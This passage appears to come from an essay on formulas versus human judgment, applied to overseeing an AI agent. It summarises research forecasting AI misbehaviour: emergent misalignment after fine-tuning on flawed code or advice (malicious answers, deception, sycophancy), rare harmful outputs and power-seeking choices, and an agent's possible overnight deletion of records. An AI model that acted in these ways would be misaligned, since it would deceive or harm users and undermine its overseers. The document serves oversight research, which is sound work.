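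Grove and Meehl later reported on 136 studies that compared a formula's predictions with clinicians' predictions about health and human behavior. The formula was clearly better in 64, the two were about equal in 64, and the clinicians were clearly better in eight. "Clearly better" meant a difference of roughly 60 percent correct against 50, or a correlation of 0.57 against 0.50. In most of the studies the clinicians had more information than the formula. The clinicians' training and experience made little difference, and the eight studies that favored them had nothing obvious in common.

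The full analysis, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), found that formulas were about 10 percent more accurate than clinicians on average. Depending on the method of analysis, formulas were substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of studies and clinicians in 6 to 16 percent. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Ægisdóttir, White and colleagues, 2006) covered 67 studies of mental health practitioners, spanning 56 years. In the 48 comparisons that met its strictest criteria, formulas were 13 percent more accurate. According to Recht, formulas did better in 52 percent of those comparisons and clinicians in 10 percent, while 38 percent were ties.

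These advantages are modest, and ties are common. Grove and Meehl count ties in favor of the formula because it is usually cheaper. The formula may not be cheaper here if somebody has to read every plan to code the cues, since an overseer doing that reading could state her prediction in the same sitting.

A formula can also beat the overseer and still predict poorly. Dawes and colleagues describe 743 parole decisions in Pennsylvania in the late 1970s, in which the interviewers' ratings had a correlation of at most 0.06 with the parolees' later conduct. A formula using the type of offense, the number of convictions and recent violations of prison rules reached 0.22, but a parole board using it would still be guessing most of the time.

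The evidence on models of the judge is less secure than it looks. In the working paper by Karelaia and Hogarth, judges averaged 0.55 and the models of those judges averaged 0.64, calculated as G × R_e. But they assumed that C was zero in many of the studies, and under that assumption a perfectly consistent copy of a judge can't do worse than the judge. They add that only tests on new cases can establish how valid these models are. The models' advantage was smaller when judges had more expertise, had a chance to learn, or had to work out the values of the cues themselves. An engineer reading an agent's plan has to work out the cue values herself, so a model of her judgments may have a smaller advantage too.

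Comparing each judge directly with the model gives better evidence. Models beat 26 of the 29 psychologists in the diagnosis study and every one of the Illinois students. The loan officers seemed to be an exception, since they were correct 74 percent of the time and their models 72 percent. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg then noticed that several of the financial ratios had very skewed distributions. He rescaled them, and this change to a few cues was enough to reverse the result, with 72 percent of the models now beating their officers.

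### Where the advantage comes from

In the two-cue example, a formula's consistency accounts for the increase from 0.28 to 0.37. The much larger increase, from 0.37 to 0.71, comes from learning the weights from outcomes. The engineer remembers some of the agent's failures, perhaps the dramatic ones, while a regression uses every job in the file without giving any of them too much weight.

Formulas also ignore whatever their designers leave out. Sarbin's counselors had an interview and a thick file, and still predicted no better than a formula that used two numbers. Grove and colleagues found that clinicians did relatively worse when the evidence included a clinical interview. An interview feels informative, as does an agent's fluent two-page plan, and people find it hard to give vivid evidence a weight of zero.

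Not every formula has all three advantages. A model of the judge is consistent but still gives weight to the worthless cues the judge relied on. An equal-weight formula is also consistent, but its weights aren't based on outcomes, and it excludes worthless cues only if the person who chose the cues left them out.

### Recht's argument

Recht thinks the historical record is unsurprising. Meehl compared people and formulas on questions with a few possible outcomes, using machine-readable data, and scored them by their average performance. Recht argues that statistical prediction wins almost by definition under those rules.

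His proof sorts the cases into groups with identical data. If a fraction q of a group's cases have the outcome, and a judge forecasts p for all of them, the group's average score is

q × S(p, 1) + (1 − q) × S(p, 0)

where S is the scoring rule. The best p depends only on q and the rule. For the Brier score, the best forecast is q itself, which is the group's past frequency if the future resembles the past. Recht calls this metrical determinism, because the choice of metric already settles what the best prediction is.

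Suppose a hundred jobs have identical coded cues and the agent fails on 30. A formula that forecasts 0.3 for each job has a Brier score of 0.21. If the engineer forecasts 0.1 for half of them and 0.5 for the other half, but both halves fail at the same rate, she gets a worse score of 0.25. Varying her forecasts can only worsen her score when the halves don't differ. But if she has noticed something uncoded, and the halves fail at 10 and 50 percent, she scores 0.17 and beats the formula. This could happen on an actual night at the firm, although Meehl's rule about equal information excludes it.

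The argument is weaker than "almost by definition" suggests, because it shows only that no judge can beat the best possible rule for the data, and the firm doesn't have that rule. Twenty yes-or-no cues define over a million possible groups, and a hundred past jobs would leave nearly all of them empty. The firm has to fill the gaps with an assumption, such as that the cues' effects add up, and a person with good intuitions could in principle fill them better. The evidence that people seldom do comes from studies since 1928, not from the argument. Recht himself says that careful statistical prediction is a delicate skill, and that it can fail when there are too few cues, too many cues or missing data.

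His conditions still help show where a formula belongs. A formula suits a yes-or-no question with a countable answer, such as whether the agent will delete records tonight. Meehl thought expertise was indispensable for open-ended questions, such as what new kind of damage the agent might do with access to the payments system. Recht also warns that people who constantly defer to formulas lose expertise and grow complacent, effects that an average score doesn't measure.

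### What clinicians objected

Grove and Meehl argue that group frequencies matter even in a single case. Many clinicians had objected to Meehl that statistics about groups don't apply to the individuals they treat. The psychologist Gordon Allport argued in 1942 that even if 80 percent of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular delinquent is certain either to reoffend or not to. Grove and Meehl answer with a prisoner whom a dictator forces to play Russian roulette once, with a choice between a revolver that has one live round in six chambers and another that has five. He will certainly either live or die, but it would be irrational for him to ignore the odds. They concede that every case belongs to many groups with different frequencies, and that nobody has a perfect rule for choosing among them. An overseer has the same difficulty with a job that is both a routine migration and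 the agent's first contact with a new database.

Clinicians also doubted that a formula from one hospital would work in another. Grove and Meehl reply that the clinicians' own experience comes from elsewhere too, and usually nobody has checked it. They add that if the best weights differ a lot between two places, an equal-weight sum will usually transfer better than either set of fitted weights. This is good advice for a firm that has borrowed a formula from another company or another agent. To check the formula, the firm needs little more than a clerk to record hits and misses over a few hundred cases.

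Some clinicians said that the results didn't apply to them personally. Grove and Meehl replied that if one or two clinicians in a hundred beat the formula, nobody is entitled to assume they are in that group without a track record. Dawes makes a similar point about critics who say that researchers picked the wrong experts. Only five of the 29 psychologists in the diagnosis study beat equal weights, and none beat the regression.

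Dawes also explains why people may honestly believe they predict better than a formula. They remember the cases they got right, and their predictions can help cause the outcomes they expect. A waiter who expects a bad tip gives worse service and gets one. An overseer's prediction can instead prevent the outcome. If the engineer expects a deletion and requires approval for every change, the deletion won't happen, and she will never learn whether she was right.

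Grove and Meehl answer the objection that the important evidence is qualitative by arguing that people can code anything they can write down, including a nurse's remark that a patient seems withdrawn. Coding may lose some detail of a case, but the studies provide little evidence that this detail helped anyone predict. Prediction also matters when the aim is to change behavior, though some critics denied this, because choosing to treat a patient or supervise an agent assumes a prediction about what will happen with and without the treatment or supervision.

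Dawes is least convincing on how to weigh different kinds of error. Two critics complained that correlations ignore the difference between rejecting a good student and admitting a weak one. He replied that they had not proposed any weighting under which the clinicians would do better. But *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules with Clinical Judgment* concludes that the differences between the rules and doctors' judgments probably came from different thresholds for declaring someone ill. If so, which is preferable depends on how harmful a missed disease is compared with a false alarm.

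An engineer who flags 40 jobs will catch more deletions than a formula that flags 10, even if the formula ranks the jobs better. To correct for this, the firm can take the 20 jobs out of 100 that each ranks as riskiest and count the deletions in each set.

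## How formulas and judges compare on AI behavior

A fair comparison gives the formula and the judges the same information and tests the formula on new cases. With AI systems, the firm should also test the formula on a newer agent than the one it was fitted to, because vendors replace their models every few months.

Comparisons that meet these conditions and include human overseers are hard to find. The confidence experiment by Steyvers and colleagues comes fairly close, if the model's own probability counts as a single-cue formula. That formula outperformed the readers, but they never saw the probability, so the result shows that the formula had a better cue, not that people combine cues badly. Most other studies compare the formula with a language model or another formula.

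### Predicting what training will do

Suppose the insurance firm wants to fine-tune its agent, which means training it further on a small set of examples. It has a thousand old sales emails, some from staff who told customers whatever they wanted to hear. Training on narrowly flawed examples like these can make a model misbehave in largely unrelated ways, and developers usually find out only by testing the trained model.

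In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (September 2026) asked whether forecasters can predict the problem from the examples alone. Their benchmark, AlignmentForecastBench, has over 5,000 questions. For each one, the forecaster estimates the probability that training a particular model on a particular dataset will noticeably increase one type of misbehavior, such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The questions cover 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 types of misbehavior.

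Ten of the datasets each contain 1,000 flawed answers, such as business advice that praises bad plans. Chen and colleagues kept only flaws that an AI safety monitor would let through. Six datasets contain ordinary factual questions and answers. The other 16 come from two public collections of training data, and some of them have flawed examples mixed in.

To find out what the training did, Chen and colleagues gave each model 200 multiple-choice questions per type of misbehavior, before and after training, and sampled 20 answers to each. One option per question was misaligned, for instance praising a user's plan to put all their savings into high-risk investments. The misbehavior counted as having emerged if the model chose such options significantly more often after training, and if the increase also exceeded

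τ = μ + Kσ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the changes that the six harmless datasets caused in the same model. They set K for each model so that harmless data would cross the threshold at most 5 percent of the time.

For the test, they held out the five most capable models and nine of the datasets. A forecaster could learn from 12 weaker models but had to predict how a stronger model would respond to unfamiliar data. The misbehavior emerged in 95 of the 426 test questions, a base rate of 22 percent.

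Seventeen leading language models first made forecasts directly. They saw a definition of the misbehavior, ten sample questions, 100 of the training examples, the rule for deciding the outcome, and a description of the target model, including how often it already misbehaved. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.48 to 0.65, so the weakest did no better than guessing. Models that forecast how training would affect their own behavior reached only 0.45.

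The formula was a logistic regression with four cues:

- the base rate, or how often this misbehavior had emerged in earlier training runs
- coherence, or how consistently the dataset pushes a model toward this misbehavior
- breadth, the dataset's highest coherence score for any misbehavior
- prior tendency, or how often the target model misbehaved this way before training

Language models supplied the coherence scores. GPT-5 searched and sampled the dataset and wrote a short report, then Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the dataset from 0 to 100 for each misbehavior. As with Wittman's scale for electroshock therapy, a judge provides the ratings and fixed weights combine them. With all four cues standardized, the formula is

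log-odds = −1.97 + 0.96 × base rate − 0.50 × coherence + 2.40 × breadth − 0.19 × prior tendency

A case that is average on every cue gets a forecast of 12 percent. If coherence and breadth are both one standard deviation higher, the forecast is 48 percent. Coherence and breadth correlate at 0.97, so their separate weights mean little, and the formula predicted just as well without coherence. The negative weight on coherence therefore doesn't mean that consistently bad examples are safer.

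The formula reached an AUROC of 0.80 and a Brier score of 0.134. Someone who always forecast the rate in the training cases, about 25 percent, would have had a worse Brier score of 0.174. An open model that Chen and colleagues had trained on the forecasting task reached a lower AUROC than the formula, 0.68.

Simplicity seems to have helped on the stronger models, where logistic regression reached an AUROC of 0.79 and more flexible formulas scored between 0.74 and 0.77. On new datasets with the weaker models, the flexible formulas did better, with AUROCs of up to 0.95 compared with 0.92 for logistic regression.

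The 0.80 figure is less certain than a sample of 426 questions would usually make it, because the questions come from only 27 training runs. When Chen and colleagues held out other random combinations of models and datasets, the AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.90.

### Better information or better combination

The direct comparison broke Meehl's rule that the formula and the judges should have the same information. The formula had base rates from over 2,000 earlier cases and ratings from an auditor that could search the whole dataset, while the prompted models had neither. The base rate alone reached an AUROC of 0.71, higher than any of the 17 prompted models.

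Chen and colleagues therefore gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same four numbers that the formula used. The language model ranked the cases about as well as the regression formula did, with an AUROC of 0.785 against 0.801. The difference is smaller than the sampling error.

GPT-5.6 Sol's Brier score was 0.206, much worse than the regression's 0.134 and worse even than the 0.174 from always forecasting the training rate. The problem was the scale of its probabilities, as with the engineer in the skill-score example. The regression had learned the right scale from thousands of outcomes, and GPT-5.6 Sol had no such feedback. It also had no information on how large an increase had to be to count for a given model, whereas the outcomes used to fit the regression already reflected this. Chen and colleagues acknowledge they haven't tested how much this handicap matters. Rescaling the language model's forecasts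 to fit past outcomes might remove much of the difference.

Which cues are most useful depends on the decision. The table gives AUROCs for all test questions together, for questions about the same misbehavior, and for questions about the same dataset.

| Cues in the formula | All questions | Same misbehavior | Same dataset |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base rate | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Base rate and prior tendency | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
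| All four | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.84 |

The base rate of sycophancy is the same for every dataset, so a developer who wants to know which of several datasets will make a model sycophantic needs someone to read the data. But a tester who already has a dataset and wants to know which misbehavior to look for could rely almost entirely on base rates.

The judges here were all language models, but the results for the formula still apply to human overseers because a cue's validity doesn't depend on who uses it. A person who saw only these four numbers would probably not rank the cases much better than the regression did.

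The judges' scores are a poor guide to how people would do, since people and the AI judge often disagreed in Hong and Roth's study. A developer who has watched dozens of fine-tuning runs may have a rough sense of the base rates, which the prompted models lacked, but she couldn't search a thousand examples for every new dataset as thoroughly as GPT-5 did. It is unclear whether her probabilities would be as badly scaled as GPT-5.6 Sol's.

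The criterion also has limits. Chen and colleagues used their forecasts to choose which examples to delete from UltraChat, a public collection of conversations. Models trained on the remaining data made fewer misaligned choices on the multiple-choice questions than models trained on all of it, but the deletions made no clear difference in long simulated conversations with GPT-4.1. A good forecast of a model's multiple-choice answers may therefore be of little use for predicting what an agent will do overnight.

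### What researchers expected

Some evidence on how human experts predict the effects of training comes from the discovery that inspired this benchmark. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, such as choosing leading Nazis as dinner guests. The team called this effect emergent misalignment. It appeared in about 20 percent of answers to a selected set of questions and about 6 percent of answers to a set the team had fixed in advance. The original GPT-4o almost never answered this way.

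Before publishing, the team surveyed AI researchers and safety researchers. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Owain Evans, the senior author, described "a little survey" that asked people to predict the result without telling them that the team had found something surprising. He told the podcast AXRP (2025) that people "really did not predict this kind of thing". A follow-up study, *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, also reports that the experts' responses showed that the effect was highly unexpected.

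These accounts don't give the number of respondents or their forecasts, so readers can't calculate a Brier score or an AUROC for the survey. It also covered only one discovery, which the team asked about because it had surprised them. The team found it by accident while testing whether models can describe their own behavior, and Evans was skeptical at first. Assessing experts on a question chosen for this reason leaves out all the results they would have predicted correctly, much as assessing an agent from its incident file leaves out its ordinary behavior.

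A formula would also have had trouble. There were no earlier cases to count, and data from weaker models might have been misleading. The supplement to the *Nature* version, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, reports that GPT-4o-mini showed almost no emergent misalignment and that GPT-4.1 showed more than GPT-4o. It adds that, as far as the team knows, nobody had predicted this type of behavior. By September 2026, Chen and colleagues had outcomes from more than 150 training runs on the weaker models, and a regression on those outcomes could make useful forecasts for stronger ones.

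The benchmark would now allow a proper comparison between formulas and people. Researchers who fine-tune models could forecast the answers to a hundred of the test questions, half with the four ratings and half without. That would show whether people lack the information or combine it badly.

### Rating what a task demands

Fine-tuning is a special case, and overseers more often want to know whether a model can handle a particular task. How hard the task looks is an unreliable cue, partly because it combines many kinds of difficulty into one impression. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rated 18 kinds separately in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*.

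Eleven of the scales cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding what other people believe. Five cover fields of knowledge. The last two measure how unusual the task is (atypicality) and how much work it bundles together (volume). Ten simple additions that must all be correct are high in volume though each is easy, and the engineer's migration is probably similar.

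Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more, with a written description and three examples for every level. A language model used these descriptions to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, and Zhou and colleagues checked its ratings against human ratings. They also recorded how easy each answer was to guess, since multiple-choice questions are easier to get right by luck.

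They then gave the questions to 15 language models and fitted a separate predictor for each model. Each predictor was a random forest, which averages many decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no checks, such as whether the demand for logical reasoning is above 3. The predictor used the 19 numbers for a question to estimate the probability that the model would answer correctly.

Unlike a weighted sum, a random forest can represent the rule that a system fails when any one ability falls short of what the task demands. In an example from the paper, a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales. It should fail a task with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second ability is too low, but it should manage a task with demands of 1, 1, 2 and 1. An equal-weight formula would treat both tasks alike because their demands have the same total.

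The predictors had an average AUROC of 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on tasks left out of the fitting, and 0.75 when whole benchmarks were left out. These averages give more weight to the stronger models. The forecasts also remained fairly well calibrated, meaning that answers with a forecast of 70 percent were right about 70 percent of the time. A vendor's headline test score would have an AUROC of 0.5 because it gives every question the same forecast.

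The ratings were compared with other formulas but not with people. A language model fine-tuned to predict success from a question's text also reached 0.84 on familiar tasks, but it fell to 0.79 on new tasks and did much worse on new benchmarks. Fitting it took 300 hours of computing per model, compared with four seconds for the random forest. A few interpretable ratings seem to transfer better than what the larger predictor learns from the wording.

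The 15 models are now obsolete, and the questions had right answers and didn't involve long sequences of actions. The insurance firm couldn't fit its own version, because a hundred jobs are far too few for a formula with 19 cues. It could still choose three or four of the scales that seem relevant, have the engineer rate each job on them, and combine the ratings in a formula that weights them equally.

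### Behavior too rare to see in testing

All these formulas learn from cases in which the behavior sometimes occurs, but a developer may see no harmful response in 1,000 test queries and then release the model to millions of users. Reading the 1,000 responses doesn't help much, because a query that produces a harmful response one time in a hundred usually looks as safe as one that never does.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured the probability that each query would produce the behavior, even when that probability was tiny. The behaviors included giving instructions for making dangerous substances and choosing actions that would increase the model's own power. They took the ten test queries with the highest probabilities and extrapolated from them with a rule from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually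 large values. If p is the probability that only one query in n exceeds, the rule is

−log(−log p) = c + d × log n

where c and d are constants fitted to the ten queries. In practice, every tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks the logarithm of p by the same factor. These figures are invented:

| Number of queries | Logarithm of p (base 10) | Highest expected probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
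| 100 | −3.00 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | −2.00 | 1% |
| 10,000 | −1.33 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 | −0.89 | 13% |

A developer who had tested 1,000 queries could measure only the first two rows. The rule supplies the other two.

For comparison, Jones and colleagues also used a simpler method that fits a bell curve to the transformed probabilities of all the test queries. Both methods use the same test data, but the bell curve depends mostly on ordinary queries. The table gives average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast was too high or too low by a factor of ten.

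| Forecast | Ten highest queries | Bell curve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest probability of a specific harmful answer for any query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries likely to produce a key piece of harmful information | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one specific harmful answer, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | 1.05 | 4.10 |

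(A system prompt is the standing instruction that a developer gives a model.)

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude corresponds to a factor of 50. But 72 percent of those forecasts were within a factor of ten, so a minority of very large misses must account for much of the average. The direction of the errors also matters, because an underestimate can lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The extrapolation underestimated the highest probability 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the bell curve.

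Jones and colleagues didn't ask people to make the same forecasts. An overseer who saw only the responses would have little evidence to use, so comparing their forecasts with the formula's would mostly show how much the probabilities they couldn't see help. The formula also relies on later queries resembling the test queries, which they may not if attackers adapt to the model. A person who knows how attackers behave might then notice a risk that the extrapolation misses.

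### From a stated probability to a decision

Most overseers can't see a model's internal probabilities, but they can ask the model to state them. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether such answers predict the model's decisions. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two groups in a social science experiment will score higher.

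For every case, they put 16 separate prompts to each model. Three asked how likely the event was, once as a number and twice as a choice of categories. The other 13 asked for a decision. Twelve of these came in matched sets of three. For example, one prompt might tell the model to act if the probability is above a third, another that missing a case is twice as bad as a false alarm, and another that a bet pays two points for a win and costs one for a loss. If r is the relative cost of a miss or the payoff of the bet, the model should act when the probability exceeds

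t = 1 / (r + 1)

which is one third in all three versions.

Smolin and Wilder assumed that a single hidden number z, the model's degree of belief, lies behind all 16 answers to a case. They predicted each decision with

log-odds of acting = α + β × log-odds of z

where α and β are fitted separately for each prompt. To test the formula, they estimated z from the three probability answers on new cases and predicted the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. They scored both with the concordance index, which extends AUROC to outcomes with more than two values. For the most capable models, it was between 0.8 and 0.95. Weaker models were much less predictable.

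For the best models, a single stated probability gave over 90 percent of the improvement over chance that the estimate from all 16 answers gave, so an overseer doesn't need all 16. Suppose the insurance firm tells its agent to merge two customer records only if it is at least 90 percent sure they match. If the agent puts the probability at 70 percent, the engineer can reasonably predict that it won't merge them.

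With a weaker model, she would also have to know how the firm had worded the instruction. Weaker models often acted only at a higher probability when the prompt described the decision as a bet, even though the stakes were equivalent. The strongest models showed little of this effect.

She should also ask in the same session where the agent will act. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, then asked for probabilities after each line of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case depended on which line of reasoning the model had followed. Decisions were usually easier to predict from a probability given after the same reasoning as the decision than from one given after different reasoning.

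These results don't necessarily contradict the evidence that a model's stated judgment can be a poor guide to its conduct, because here the model estimated a fact and then made a single decision that depended on that fact, under a clear rule. The comparison is much less direct when someone asks a model whether deleting records would be acceptable, then leaves it running overnight as an agent with access to a database. Smolin and Wilder also had no human judges, so they didn't test whether an overseer who saw the stated probability would give it enough weight.

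The table sets the studies side by side.

| Study | Behavior | Judge | Formula | Information given to each | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steyvers and colleagues | Whether a model's answer is right | People | The model's own probability | People: the question, answer and explanation. Formula: the hidden probability. | AUROC 0.59 to 0.60 for people, 0.75 to 0.78 for the formula |
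| Chen and colleagues, direct forecasts | Whether training will increase a misbehavior | 17 language models | Logistic regression | Judges: 100 training examples and a description of the model. Formula: two ratings of the dataset, the base rate and the model's prior tendency. | AUROC 0.48 to 0.65 for the judges, 0.80 for the formula |
| Chen and colleagues, equal cues | The same | GPT-5.6 Sol | The same | Both had the formula's four cues. The judge also had 100 training examples but no past outcomes to set its scale. | AUROC 0.785 for the judge, 0.801 for the formula; Brier score 0.206 and 0.134 |
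| Survey that Evans described to AXRP | Whether flawed code makes a model broadly malicious | AI and safety researchers | None | A request to predict the result, with no hint that it was surprising | Respondents didn't expect it |
| Zhou and colleagues | Whether a model will answer a question correctly | None | Random forest | 18 ratings of the question's demands and how guessable the answer is | AUROC 0.84 on familiar tasks, 0.81 on new tasks, 0.75 on new benchmarks |
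| Jones and colleagues | Rare harmful responses and misaligned choices | None | Extrapolation from the ten highest probabilities, against a bell curve | Both had the same 100 to 1,000 test queries | Error for the riskiest query: 1.7 powers of ten, against 2.4 for the bell curve |
| Smolin and Wilder | A model's decisions under uncertainty | None | Logistic model with one hidden belief | The model's answers to other prompts about the same case | Concordance of 0.8 to 0.95 for the most capable models |

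## Dividing the work between overseer and formula

Einhorn's pathologists were better at rating features than at combining them. Much of the older evidence fits that pattern, which suggests that people should notice and rate the cues and a formula should combine them. The regression that forecast the effects of training worked this way, with language models as the raters. There is little direct evidence that this helps people oversee AI agents, so a firm that adopts it should keep records to check whether it does.

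### A procedure for the firm

For a yes-or-no question with a countable answer, the kind that Recht thinks suits a formula, an evening at the insurance firm could go like this:

1. The engineer reads the agent's plan and rates every cue by the written coding rules.
2. She writes down her own forecast before she sees the formula's, as participants did in human-automated judge learning.
3. A spreadsheet computes the formula's forecast. If it exceeds a threshold that the firm chose in advance, the agent has to stop for approval.
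4. She may override that decision only by naming a fact that the formula doesn't already use and that a colleague could check. She records the fact and her revised forecast.
5. In the morning, somebody else records what the agent did and scores both forecasts.

If the same reason keeps appearing in the override log, the firm can make it a cue. Dawes and colleagues recommend this even for something as subjective as how much an interviewer likes a candidate, because one can then measure its validity instead of arguing about it. Grove and Meehl suggest taping case conferences to collect the facts that clinicians raise for or against a decision, but collecting them in the override log takes less effort.

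### The broken leg

Meehl described the best case for overriding a formula. In his example, a formula predicts from a professor's age, field and personality that he will almost certainly go to the movies tonight, but then his doctor mentions that the professor has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would override the formula. It has no cue for broken legs because they are too rare for a regression to estimate their weight, but anyone can confirm the fracture and knows that it makes a trip to the movies unlikely.

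The corrupt table in the old database counts as a broken leg if the engineer can point to it and has good reason to think the agent will delete what it can't read. Her feeling that tonight's plan is careless doesn't count, because a colleague can't check it and the formula already includes her rating of the plan.

The trouble is that people see broken legs everywhere. Dawes tested this on his own department at Oregon, which was about to reject graduate applicants automatically if their grades and test scores fell below a cut-off. He told the admissions committee that it would see only those who had passed, then secretly slipped in any applicant below the cut-off who seemed to have a special strength that the numbers missed. His colleagues didn't notice, and they rated none of these applicants highly enough to have any chance of admission. For each one, there was somebody above the cut-off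 with a comparable strength. (This shows that the committee agreed with the cut-off, not that the rejected applicants would have done badly.)

Frequent adjustments also have to be surprisingly good to help. If the engineer adjusts the formula's forecasts, and her adjustments are unrelated to the forecasts themselves, the achievement of the result is

(R + s·v) / √(1 + s²)

where R is the formula's achievement, s is the spread of her adjustments relative to the spread of the formula's forecasts, and v is the correlation between her adjustments and the outcome. In the two-cue example, the fitted formula has an achievement of 0.71. Worthless adjustments half as large as the formula's own variation would lower it to 0.63, and v would have to reach 0.17 for her to break even.

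Even an engineer with real knowledge has little to gain from adjusting the formula's forecasts. If her residual agreement (C) is 0.2, her adjustments correlate with the outcome at 0.14, and adjusting by that much would still lower her accuracy slightly, from 0.71 to 0.70. With much smaller adjustments, she could reach 0.72 at best. A true broken leg is different because she leaves nearly every forecast alone and is almost always right when she changes one.

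### What happens when people can override

Most of the evidence on overrides comes from criminal justice, and none of what follows involves AI agents. Dawes and colleagues describe an experiment in which people picked the winners of a baseball award. The researchers had correctly told them that the candidate whose team finished higher won 70 percent of the time. Always following this rule would have produced 14 correct answers, but people averaged fewer. Those who knew a lot about baseball did worse than those who didn't, apparently because they used the rule less. Dawes and colleagues admit that researchers have tried this kind of experiment in only a few contexts.

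Far more data comes from American federal probation, where officers may change the risk level that a formula assigns. *Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) examined 259,571 people under supervision. Officers made 13,228 discretionary overrides, each of which required a written justification and a supervisor's approval. For the people whose levels were overridden in this way, the formula's original levels predicted arrest within two years with an AUROC of 0.67, compared with 0.63 for the officers' revised levels.

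The officers' stated reasons suggest why. They most often cited substance abuse, in 25 percent of overrides, and cited criminal history in another 10 percent. The formula already counts both, so the officers were counting them twice.

The officers may have been right about the danger, and closer supervision may then have prevented the arrests. Cohen and colleagues reply that the overall arrest rate was 15 percent under both the original and the revised levels, but the two rates had to match because they cover the same people and the same arrests. An earlier study of the same formula, which they also describe, answers the objection better. In that study, people with overrides were arrested about as often as others at the same original level. Closer supervision could still have hidden a real difference, but only if it reduced arrests by almost exactly the amount of that difference.

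The federal result is fairly typical. *A scoping review and meta-analyses of clinical override use* (2025) gathered 21 studies of eight risk assessment tools. In the studies that analyzed overridden cases separately, the AUROC fell from 0.67 before the override to 0.59 after.

Some of this loss may reflect caution rather than bad forecasting. In *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory*, 94 percent of overrides raised the risk level. An officer may accept the formula's estimate of the odds but still raise the level because a missed danger would be worse than an unnecessary restriction.

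*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) compares each bail judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, so a judge who was merely strict would have matched the algorithm. On average, the judges' overrides raised pretrial misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70 percent would have done better by deciding at random.

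The other ten percent of judges beat the algorithm. They had about as many years of experience as their colleagues and overrode it about as often, but they seemed to make better use of facts that the algorithm lacked. The weaker judges gave too much weight to out-of-state addresses. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reports a sample of only 62 judges, so the successful group is about six people.

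There is also evidence that people can catch a formula's mistakes. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied staff who screened calls to a child maltreatment hotline using a risk score. The staff followed the tool less often when the score shown was a wrong estimate of the risk, although overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Perhaps the calls plainly contradicted some of the wrong scores, which would make these cases more like broken-leg cases, where a person knows a decisive fact that the formula leaves out.

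*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to intervene when recommendations were least accurate. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) concludes from several experiments that people typically depart from algorithms in the wrong cases.

But the formula sometimes predicts worse than people do. In the first randomized field trial of a risk score for judges, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe it, the score alone misclassified more defendants than the judges did on their own. Judges who saw the score followed it 70 percent of the time, and their error rates didn't change significantly.

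If the firm would rather leave the decision with the engineer, it could design the advice to complement her judgment. In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024), people made 25 hypothetical hiring decisions with help from one of several algorithms. They did better with recommendations that complemented their judgment than with ones designed simply to identify the best hire. The most helpful algorithm was designed on the assumption that people would follow its advice only when unsure.

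### Scoring the override log

The federal officers had to write down their reasons, and accuracy still fell, so a written reason isn't enough. The firm also has to check afterwards whether the reason was any good. These four log entries are invented:

| Reason for the override | Formula's forecast | Engineer's forecast | Deletion? | Formula's squared error | Engineer's squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
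| One table is corrupt | 0.15 | 0.90 | Yes | 0.72 | 0.01 |
| New database version | 0.10 | 0.50 | Yes | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| The plan reads badly | 0.20 | 0.60 | No | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| The job looks hard | 0.30 | 0.60 | No | 0.09 | 0.36 |

The engineer's whole lead, a total error of 0.98 against 1.66, comes from the corrupt table. Without that table, she is slightly behind (0.97 against 0.94). The last two reasons repeat cues that the formula already has, so the firm's rule should have barred them.

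Four entries prove nothing, of course. Suppose the engineer overrides only toward caution, on jobs where the formula's forecasts average 10 percent. If she knows something, the agent should fail on more than 10 percent of those jobs. To have about a four-in-five chance of a statistically significant result, the firm needs roughly this many entries:

| True failure rate on the overridden jobs | Overrides needed | Jobs needed, if she overrides 5% of them |
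| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 30 | 600 |
| 20% | 100 | 2,000 |
| 15% | 350 | 7,000 |

So a log can confirm strong knowledge in a reasonable time, but most firms won't be able to tell weak knowledge from none. Pooling several overseers fills the log faster. However, if overseers differ as much as the bail judges did, the pooled result won't show which few should keep the right to override.

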